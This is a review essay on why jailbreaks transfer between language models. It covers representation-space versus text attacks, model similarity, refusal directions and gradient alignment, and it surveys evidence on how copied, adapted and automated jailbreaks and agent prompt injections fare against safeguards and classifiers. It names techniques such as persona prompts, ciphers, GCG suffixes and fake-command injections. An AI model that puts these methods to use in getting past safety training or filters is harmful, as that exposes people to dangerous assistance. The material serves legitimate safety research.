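Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why noise transfers between image classifiers and jailbreak text transfers between chatbots, but jailbreak images don't transfer between vision-language models. They distinguish attacks in data space, which change the input, from attacks in representation space, which change the vectors inside a model. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks usually don't unless the two models arrange their internal vectors in the same way.

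They prove this for a simple case in which two networks compute the same function with different internal vectors. Suppose network A turns an input $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its output as the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x)$. To make network B, apply the same rotation $Q$ to the numbers and to the weights. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so

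$$(Qw) \cdot (Q\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

and the networks give the same output for every input. An attacker who changes $x$ therefore changes both outputs equally, whether the new input is a sentence or gibberish.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $v$ directly to the internal numbers. A's output changes by $w \cdot v$, so the most effective $v$ of a given length points along $w$. The same $v$ changes B's output by $(Qw) \cdot v$. The transfer ratio is B's change divided by A's:

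$$R = \frac{(Qw) \cdot v}{w \cdot v} = \frac{(Qw) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If the rotation is random, these are two unrelated directions, and in a space with many dimensions unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The average size of the cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. With 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B's internal vectors, that comes to about 1.2%. An attack that moves A's output by 100 units would typically move B's by about 1.2, and half the time in the wrong direction.

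Three sets of experiments accompany the proof. Gupta and colleagues built representation-space attacks on image classifiers that matched the strength of well-known pixel attacks on the source model but didn't transfer. On language models they used soft prompts, which are vectors that replace words and don't have to match any real token. These jailbroke the models they were built on but failed on others.

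The soft prompts did transfer, often at full strength, among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model that differed only in some extra training. The average cosine between two versions' internal vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different teams. But some of those cross-team pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Much like the networks in the proof, these pairs appear to have a similar internal structure that is rotated from one model to the other.

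The last experiments used vision-language models. Suffixes built with GCG on one of these models transferred to others, although the success rate depended on the target. Gupta and colleagues then bypassed the image encoder and connector by optimising a change to the vectors that the connector passes to the language model. This transferred too, which suggests that ordinary image jailbreaks fail to transfer because connectors differ between models. An outside attacker can't submit such vectors, so the experiment doesn't provide a way round this obstacle.

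The hypothesis fits these results well, but the proof doesn't cover all of them. A picture is an input, so an image jailbreak should transfer perfectly between two networks that compute the same function. To explain why it doesn't, Gupta and colleagues have to add that connectors differ enough to make changing the picture equivalent to changing the internal vectors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, says that text avoids this problem because it enters through a shared tokenizer. The tokenizer is only loosely shared, since each family of language models has its own.

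Real language models also don't compute the same function, and they may differ most on gibberish. Being able to give two models the same input therefore makes transfer possible but doesn't make it likely, and something else must explain why many suffixes failed on preference-trained models.

Under this account, gibberish should transfer, because a garbled suffix is text and reaches every chatbot in the same form, just as a persuasive story does. The attacks that should fail to transfer are those like soft prompts, which nobody could type. Restricting an attacker to real tokens therefore helps transfer, whether or not a person can read the result.

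### Similar models tend to fail on the same prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for what distinguishes jailbreaks that transfer from those that don't. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They put each of 313 harmful requests into 33 jailbreak forms, which made 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

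A prompt's strength is its average score over the ten answers, and the prompt counts as a success if its best answer scores at least 0.5. Most prompts got the same score every time, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a test with a single answer could have recorded either a success or a failure.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal vector about 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others whose vectors were closest. Let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be the complete sets of prompt-and-neighbour pairs for the two models. The similarity is the number of pairs in both sets, divided by the number in at least one:

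$$m(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If the models share $s$ of the 100 neighbours on average, the similarity equals $s/(200 - s)$. A similarity of 0.28 means they share about 44 neighbours, and 0.42 means about 59. Two unrelated arrangements would share about one.

An attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. Prediction was never poor for highly similar pairs, though it was also good for some dissimilar ones. The link between similarity and prediction was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, forming 15 pairs, four of which matched models from the same family.

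This comparison measures transfer as the chance that a prompt that broke the target had scored higher on the source than a prompt that didn't. This shows how well the source model ranks prompts for the target, not how often they work. The transfer measure could be high even if a heavily defended target resisted 99% of the prompts, as long as the few that succeeded were the strongest on the source. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the result can't show whether attacks transfer better from strong models to weak ones than from weak ones to strong ones.

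### Making one model more like another

Similar models often have the same developer, training data and safety training, any of which could explain why they fail on the same prompts. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly. They used distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student itself had written, because fine-tuning can otherwise erode a model's safeguards. The student saw none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

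Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in two other pairs. After these increases, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher in all three pairs.

In the part of this result that uses a fixed collection of 10,329 prompts, distillation changed neither the prompts nor the teacher. The average success of "strong" prompts against the teacher could therefore rise only because a different set of prompts counted as strong on the student. Success on the student became a better predictor of success on the teacher, although no prompt became more effective against it.

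In a talk, Angell (2026) gave the example of AIM, a well-known jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot in a story. Its average strength on Qwen-2.5-7B was nearly 0.9, while Llama-3.1-8B mostly resisted it. After Qwen had imitated Llama's harmless answers, it also began to refuse AIM. Prompts like this would then drop out of the "strong" set, raising the average success of the remaining prompts on Llama.

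The test with newly built attacks doesn't have this limitation. Angell and colleagues ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes built after distillation transferred better to the teacher at every level of strength. In his talk, Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models but close to 50% or more for the larger ones. All the suffixes were gibberish, so greater similarity between models can improve transfer without any change in readability.

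Shared ancestry probably matters for the same reason. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one original model. They built a suffix on mixtures of three versions, always targeting the mixture that was currently most resistant, and report consistently high transfer to a mixture of two other versions. The original models included chat models with safety training, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the merged models may have inherited the same refusal behavior as well as the same representation of language.

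A listener at the talk objected that a model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that someone could construct such a counterexample, and pointed to the size of the study, which used over 10,000 jailbreak prompts with ten answers to each. With that many prompts, the pattern is unlikely to depend on a few unusual ones. But similarity on harmless prompts can't be enough for transfer if two models this similar can differ in whether they refuse harmful ones.

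### Why personas transfer better than ciphers

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later version of this work, adds a comparison of jailbreak types. Persona attacks, which assign the model a role or give the request a sympathetic purpose, transferred far more often than cipher attacks, which disguise the request by encoding it or removing letters. In the talk, Angell said that garbled suffixes, like ciphers, are less successful and less transferable than personas. The proposed reason is that natural language uses representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

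This is the most direct support for readable attacks that any of these explanations gives. It also separates readability from human authorship, because people invented the ciphers, such as removing a request's vowels or encoding it in base64. No program optimised these ciphers against a source model, so their poor transfer can't come from overfitting in the usual sense.

A simpler explanation is that many models can't read the cipher. In one of Angell's examples, a request for help with malicious software had its vowels removed. The model recognised that the user wanted to control another computer, but it gave ordinary advice about remote access, neither refusing nor providing anything harmful. The 20 models also varied widely in size, and a model with 500 million parameters may be unable to decode text that a model with 70 billion can. Ciphers might therefore transfer well among capable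 models and fail on others, for reasons that have little to do with how the models represent harmful requests.

Unlike ciphers, garbled suffixes leave the request in plain English and add nonsense after it. A target model can therefore interpret the request correctly and still refuse it. Grouping ciphers and suffixes as "unreadable" combines attacks that may fail for different reasons.

Personas are also stronger attacks. Angell described them as both the most transferable and the most successful overall, and strength on the source model was one of the two factors that predicted transfer. If the average persona prompt is stronger than the average cipher, it should transfer more often even if readability makes no difference. Comparing persona and cipher prompts of equal strength on the same source model would show how much of the gap in transfer rates remains.

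Readable persona attacks don't always transfer either. AIM worked extremely well on three to six of the 20 models and poorly on the rest. Its story is easy to follow, but its success apparently depended on how each developer had trained the model to respond to such stories.

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), a persona that a genetic algorithm had developed on GPT-4o-mini reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Qwen2.5-14B. The larger effect on GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4o-mini, would be expected if similar models share weaknesses. However, fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Adding the personas to PAP's persuasive rewrites raised the attack success rate by 10% to 30% across models compared with PAP alone.

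### How far a suffix pushes a model away from refusal

Whether a model refuses might depend on something more specific than its overall representation of text. Earlier research found a refusal direction inside several chatbots. Researchers find it by subtracting a model's average internal vector for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Adding this vector $v$ makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

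Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether this direction explains why some suffixes work more widely than others. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. If $a$ is the model's internal vector for a request alone and $a_s$ the vector for the request with suffix $s$, the suffix's push is

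$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a_s \cdot v$$

A large push means that the suffix moves the model's internal state far from refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured how far the suffix moved that state in other directions, and how strongly the request activated refusal to begin with.

Push was the strongest suffix-related predictor on all four models. The table gives the effect of a push one standard deviation above average, with the other measured factors held at their average. The odds are calculated from the published coefficients.

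| Model | Coefficient for push | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.05 | 21 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | 32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.61 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | 3 |

On three of the models, attacks were also less likely to succeed when the request itself strongly activated the refusal direction, and on Vicuna this activation had an even larger effect than push. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, helping the attack on two models and hurting it on the other two.

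Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix works better on a new request when that request is similar in meaning to the one it was built for, such as when both are about fraud. It did, but only slightly, with similarity in meaning accounting for less than 5% of the variation on every model. This result doesn't show whether readable suffixes transfer better, because the suffixes all came from GCG and the study didn't measure their meaning or readability.

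Most of these results also concern transfer between requests on a single model, which is closer to universality than to transfer between models. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on one pair, in both directions. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked fairly often on Qwen-2.5-3B, and a larger push was again associated with more success. Hardly any suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama, and none of the factors had a statistically significant effect in that direction.

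The strength of the target's safeguards can explain this difference, because a suffix that gets past the more resistant model has probably achieved a larger push than the weaker model requires. A symmetric measure of similarity can't explain it, because Llama is as similar to Qwen as Qwen is to Llama.

To test whether push causes success, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward push. On Llama-3.2-1B, the number of successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 at the best of six settings. At the two strongest settings it fell below 552, perhaps because the search put too little weight on the original goal of getting the model to agree. They also reworded requests in ordinary language and found that versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to attack, though the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama).

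The rewording experiment suggests how a readable attack could work in the same way as a garbled suffix. A fictional setting or a respectable purpose might make the model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one. If so, a readable prompt and a garbled suffix that shift the target model's representation equally should work about equally well, and readability would matter only if it makes a shift in the source model more likely to occur in the target too.

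Some evidence suggests that different jailbreaks work through a shared mechanism. The forum post *jailbreak steering generalization* describes a study that measured how jailbreaks shifted the internal vectors of four open chat models. The attacks included GCG suffixes, and the shifts fell into groups such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style. Steering a model's internal state with the average shift from one group also made it more resistant to jailbreaks from other groups, which would be surprising if every kind of attack had a separate mechanism.

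Angell is less convinced. He thinks garbled suffixes may work by interfering with the refusal direction, as features in superposition can interfere with one another. Personas seem to him to work more subtly, by putting a model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be harmless. Both views could be partly right, since two attacks can start from different features of the prompt and still both reduce refusal.

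### Gradient alignment

The oldest of these explanations comes from research on image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues identified conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between simple models. Demontis and colleagues (2019), cited by Ball and colleagues, later argued that transfer also depends on the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients.

A short calculation shows why gradients should matter. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the source and target models' losses at the same input. An attacker takes a small step of length $\varepsilon$ along $g_S$. The target's loss rises by about

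$$\varepsilon \lVert g_T \rVert \cos(g_S, g_T)$$

If the attacker could use the target's own gradient, the rise would be $\varepsilon \lVert g_T \rVert$, which is the largest possible. The cosine between the two gradients is therefore the fraction of this maximum rise that the transferred attack achieves.

This has the same form as the transfer ratio for Gupta and colleagues' rotated networks, and it explains both of their cases. Those networks compute the same function, so their gradients with respect to the input are identical and the cosine is 1. Their gradients with respect to the internal numbers are $w$ and $Qw$, which are nearly perpendicular. The distinction between data space and representation space therefore adds to the gradient-alignment explanation by specifying where the gradients have to agree.

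The same calculation gives a test for natural-looking images. Suppose an attacker may move only in on-manifold directions, and let $g_S^{\text{on}}$ and $g_T^{\text{on}}$ be the parts of the two gradients in those directions. For steps of equal length, the natural-looking attack does more damage to the target only if

$$\frac{\cos(g_S^{\text{on}}, g_T^{\text{on}})}{\cos(g_S, g_T)} > \frac{\lVert g_T \rVert}{\lVert g_T^{\text{on}} \rVert}$$

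Shamir and colleagues measured the ratio on the right at about 5.5 for an ImageNet classifier. If that figure is typical, a natural-looking attack can transfer better than an unconstrained one of the same size only if the cosine between the two models' gradients is at least 5.5 times as large in on-manifold directions as it is overall. With an overall cosine of 0.1, the on-manifold cosine would have to exceed 0.55. With an overall cosine above 0.18, the condition couldn't be met, because no cosine is greater than 1.

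That condition is hard to meet, which may help explain why successful natural-looking attacks tend to make large changes. But the formula applies only to small steps, and a large edit can fool several models even if their gradients were barely aligned at the original input.

The account is also less useful for text. Replacing one token with another jumps between separate points, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect. GCG uses gradients to choose promising replacements and then has to test them. Two language models could also have dissimilar gradients at a prompt and still both respond to the same persuasive sentence.

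### Where the explanations conflict

| Explanation | What makes transfer more likely | What it implies about readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Data space and representation space | The attack changes an input that both models process in the same way | No advantage as such, since gibberish is also text |
| Shared representations | The models are similar and the attack is strong on the source | An advantage if models agree more about ordinary language |
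| Refusal direction | The attack also moves the target away from refusal | No advantage if both kinds of text achieve the same push |
| Gradient alignment | Small changes affect both models in the same way | An advantage if gradients agree much more in natural directions |

Two of these accounts appear to disagree about whether independently developed models are similar, but they measure similarity differently. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts fail to transfer between independently developed models, whose internal vectors have a cosine similarity near zero. Angell and colleagues say that such models share representations and that this is why jailbreaks transfer. But they compare only which prompts are neighbours, and rotating a model's internal vectors doesn't change that. Gupta and colleagues' networks A and B would have the maximum neighbour similarity of 1 and a cosine similarity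 near zero. Text attacks would transfer between them and soft prompts wouldn't, as both accounts predict.

Researchers disagree about how well garbled suffixes transfer. In the later version of their work, Gupta and colleagues say that attacks in data space "transfer readily", but Angell says that suffixes transfer less well than the original GCG study reported. Meade and colleagues' results favour Angell, at least for models with preference training. The distinction between data space and representation space can't explain why suffixes fail to transfer, or why personas and ciphers differ, because all of these attacks are text.

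The accounts also disagree about how much safety training matters. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, rather than just safety training's failure to cover unusual inputs. Ball and colleagues trace jailbreaks' success to refusal in particular, which safety training can change while leaving most other representations alone. Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat is a useful case because it seemed about as safe as the original but was much easier to break. Nobody has published its neighbour similarity to the original, but if it is high, overall similarity is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack.

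Some attacks may also fail to transfer because they overfit to their source model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) therefore proposes an attack that doesn't rely on overfitted sequences. Overfitting is compatible with all four explanations, since an overfitted suffix depends on features, gradients or a refusal direction peculiar to its source model. Many models can share a feature that people can't see, as image classifiers do with non-robust features.

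### Separating readability from strength and similarity

None of the studies varied readability while holding the other factors constant. Angell and colleagues' data would allow a start, because they contain readable and unreadable prompts for the same requests, with ten answers from each of 20 models. Researchers could estimate how the log-odds of success on the target depend on each factor:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_T + \beta_1 \cdot \text{strength} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{similarity} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{readability} + \beta_4 \cdot \text{readability} \times \text{similarity}$$

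Here $p$ is the probability that the prompt works on the target, and $\alpha_T$ accounts for some targets being easier to break than others. A positive $\beta_3$ would mean that readable prompts transfer better than unreadable ones of equal strength, between equally similar models.

This wouldn't be conclusive, since personas and ciphers differ in much more than readability. In a better experiment, researchers would generate new prompts with a single search method, switching only its readability term on or off and keeping the length and number of attempts the same. They would pair readable and garbled prompts that make the same request and are equally strong on the source model, then test both on a range of targets. They could then distil the source towards one target, generate new prompts, and see whether the gap in transfer between readable and garbled prompts changes.

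They would also need to check that each target understands the prompts. They could attach the same garbled text to harmless requests and see whether the target can still follow them, which the comparison of ciphers and personas left uncertain. Matching on strength would exclude the many gibberish suffixes that are stronger than any readable prompt, so they should also report results for the unmatched prompts. An attacker choosing between two methods cares about total success on the target, including any advantage from greater strength.

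The explanations predict different outcomes. If readable attacks work by using what all models learned from human language, their advantage should remain after the matching and be largest between dissimilar models, which would make $\beta_4$ negative. If refusal explains the advantage, it should disappear once researchers also account for each prompt's push on the target. If readable prompts seemed to transfer better only because they were stronger, longer or had more attempts, the matching alone should remove the advantage.

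## How far can ordinary users get with readable attacks?

Once someone has found an unreadable attack, anyone can paste it into a chatbot as easily as a readable one. Readability matters more when an attack stops working. A user who understands why a story worked can write a different one, but replacing an unreadable suffix usually takes a new search, with code and a source model. The danger from ordinary users therefore depends on how often copied prompts still work and how much people gain by adapting them.

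### People who copy a prompt

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of the platforms had identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, and 803 accounts had created at least one. Visitors to the website JailbreakChat could see which prompts were working. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first, and users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could lose its place. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) assembled 448 jailbreaks from sites like JailbreakChat and from Reddit, Discord and GitHub.

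Developers can read the same lists and train their models to refuse the most popular prompts. That may be why, in the tests on GPT-4.1, well-known human jailbreaks did worse than the bare requests. Developers also ask for reports. Anthropic, for example, runs a programme where researchers can submit jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives figures for how quickly old prompts stop working on newer models. 0DIN, a bug-bounty company, tested jailbreaks it already knew on successive Anthropic models and found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 during the testing, after one viral jailbreak drew regulators' attention. A forum reader would probably have had fewer working prompts than 0DIN, which also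 receives reports of prompts that never circulated.

Protection varies a lot between models and between kinds of request. The red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the team's leader, Davies, compares two models released six months apart. The older one took about ten minutes to break because a public attack the team already knew still worked, while the newer one took more than seven hours. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological weapons but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Someone who copies a prompt to get abusive text may therefore succeed on a model that would resist the same person's questions about pathogens.

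A casual user can also try another company's model. Davies reports that his team took between 30 minutes and five hours to break the latest models from different companies. Transfer helps people with no technical skill here, because someone with a prompt that works on several models only has to find one with weak safeguards.

### People who adapt a prompt

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public prompts to do badly, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas. This gave them 67 techniques, including fictional settings, false claims of authority and text encodings. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. In July 2026 the team tried all 1,500 on four leading models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant help with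 at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as explosives or hacking.

| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations that worked (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the success rate from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, but made no visible difference on the other two models. The expert mostly did better in fields where random combinations already worked, so Timm and colleagues think expertise helps exploit existing weaknesses more efficiently rather than uncover new ones.

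These attacks weren't produced by a search against a source model, so they couldn't overfit to one. But hundreds of them worked on two models and none worked on the other two. Evidently, whether a human-designed attack transfers depends heavily on the target's defences. The published results don't separate readable attacks from encoded ones, so we can't tell from them which kind did better.

The zeros are less conclusive than they look. If a share $p$ of all random combinations worked on a model, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be

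$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.3%. Up to three combinations in every thousand could therefore work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By a similar argument, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one at random would cost more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. These prices assume that the attacker has the team's software. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has in fact got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

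Public competitions show what happens when people can see a model's replies and keep trying. The security company Gray Swan runs them on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a code editor. Competitors try to make an agent break its rules, for instance by showing one patient another patient's records. They often use indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent will read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest such competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one limited to indirect attacks.

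| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

About one attempt in 30 succeeded in each competition, and competitors broke every model. In the later competition, a success took about 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt takes two minutes, 200 attempts take less than seven hours, which a determined amateur could manage.

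Most amateurs would need longer, because a few skilled people pull up the average. Gray Swan profiles a competitor who worked in application security and tied for the most successes in the 2025 competition, with 924. The average participant had about 31. The later competition was also easier than a real attack, because competitors saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their separate safety filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

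*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competitions, up to August 2026. Some evidence suggests that newer models resist attacks better. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. At Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5%, about 30 would have been expected to succeed. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

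### How well human-written attacks transfer

Many of the successful attacks also worked on other models. A talk about the 2025 competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Some attacks were templates with a blank for the harmful task, so reusing them takes no skill. One template worked on 45% to 58% of the tasks on three Gemini models, and on 33% for two models from other companies.

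Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their competition. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Zou, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern earlier in the year.

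People wrote both groups of attacks, so human authorship can't explain why only one group transferred. Attack strength is a better explanation, as it was for suffixes that transferred from a resistant Llama model to a weaker Qwen model but rarely in the other direction. Neither competition included machine-made gibberish for comparison, so the transfer rates don't show that readable attacks transfer better than gibberish.

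The figures for Opus 4.5 also need some caution because they come from only 44 attacks. Competitors could develop an attack on one model and then adapt it for another, so some attacks counted as coming from Opus 4.5 may already have worked on other models, which would partly explain their transfer.

Many of these attacks are readable only in the sense that a person can see the trick. In one popular template, the attacker tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel. The kinds of attack that transferred best, at around 30%, imitated software commands, formatting marks or earlier messages in the conversation. These don't look like ordinary email, but people can write, understand and modify them without access to a model's weights, which is more useful to an ordinary attacker than making the text look natural.

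Competitors' results are weak evidence about people with no experience, because competitors choose to enter and compete for money. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It gave novices access to language models for biology tasks with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and the vast majority reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a measured success rate. The models may also have refused few of the tasks to begin with, since the tasks had legitimate uses.

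### Skilled attackers with computing power

By the time of Davies's talk, AISI's red team had broken every model it tested, but doing so had become harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team members are full-time specialists with their own software, and to break another system they used a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts. An amateur working by hand should expect to take much longer.

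Much of the added difficulty comes from classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked red-teamers for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions from a protected Anthropic model. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from an unprotected model. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. The final system had about one serious vulnerability per 200,000 queries, where a serious vulnerability is a strategy that got answers to more than five of the eight questions.

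Automated search has done better against Anthropic's classifiers, though not necessarily against the same version. Davies and others developed one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which computes a prefix, a string placed before the request, without access to the classifier's weights. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, compares it with 27 other jailbreaks on three protected Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests. The table shows how often the classifier failed to block the exchange and how much of its normal test accuracy the model lost under the attack.

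| Attack | Not blocked (%) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Computed prefix | 92–100 | Less than 5% |
| Best expert-written prompt in ordinary language | Up to 84 | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92 | About a third |
| Most other attacks | Near 0 | Varies |

An exchange that gets past the classifier isn't always a successful attack, because the model may still refuse. Even so, a computer found the best attack on these well-protected systems. The second-best was readable, but it came from a professional red-teaming organisation.

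Persistence also works better than clever wording on the newest models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks could also bypass published defences, including some that had reported attack success rates of zero.

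Someone with enough skill and hardware may not need an adversarial prompt. Davies says developers have made much less progress in protecting models whose weights are public, because an attacker can change the weights to remove the safeguards.

### Are the answers any use?

A model can comply and still give a poor answer. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". According to a summary by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, the study tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku using questions in mathematics and biology. The tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%. PAIR and TAP caused some of the largest losses, perhaps because their rephrasing changed the request in some prompts.

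Zhu, Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models with their 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The questions were harmless, but the skills they tested resemble those needed for dangerous biology. If $A_0$ is a model's normal accuracy and $A_j$ its accuracy under a jailbreak, the loss is

$$1 - \frac{A_j}{A_0}$$

The table shows percentage accuracy, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The last column shows the average loss in accuracy across the five sets, calculated from the published accuracies.

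| Model | Biology knowledge | Difficult science questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9 → 87.8 | 92.4 → 87.3 | 8% |

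The performance lost to jailbreaking shrinks steadily as models improve. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking does better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. The measure understates the loss for weaker models, because guessing among four options scores 25%. Counting only performance above that level, Haiku 4.5 loses 64% on the difficult science questions, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking loses 8%.

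The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of attack. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks were ciphers, which greatly lowered weaker models' accuracy because those models often couldn't decode the question. The loss from role-play and similar attacks fell sharply from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4 and mostly stayed below 10% on stronger models. GCG's gibberish suffixes barely lowered accuracy on any model, presumably because the question itself remains in plain English. Across all the attacks, longer prompts lowered accuracy more, but the prompt's perplexity had no significant effect. Readable attacks therefore don't generally produce better answers than gibberish, though they clearly produce better answers than ciphers.

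This doesn't overturn the earlier result for PAIR and TAP. All 28 jailbreaks used fixed templates, and none used a language model to rephrase the request, so nobody has shown that the penalty for rephrasing has disappeared. The figures also reflect a careful attacker, since the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score. Someone who pastes in a prompt and asks once would do somewhat worse.

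Jailbreaks may still greatly reduce performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training carried out open-ended biology research under nine jailbreaks, and its score fell by 40% on average. One simple cipher lowered the score by only 1.7%, while a prompt that hid the request in a long series of examples lowered it by 76%. The researchers had adapted the attacks to this setting fairly crudely, and an expert might lose less performance.

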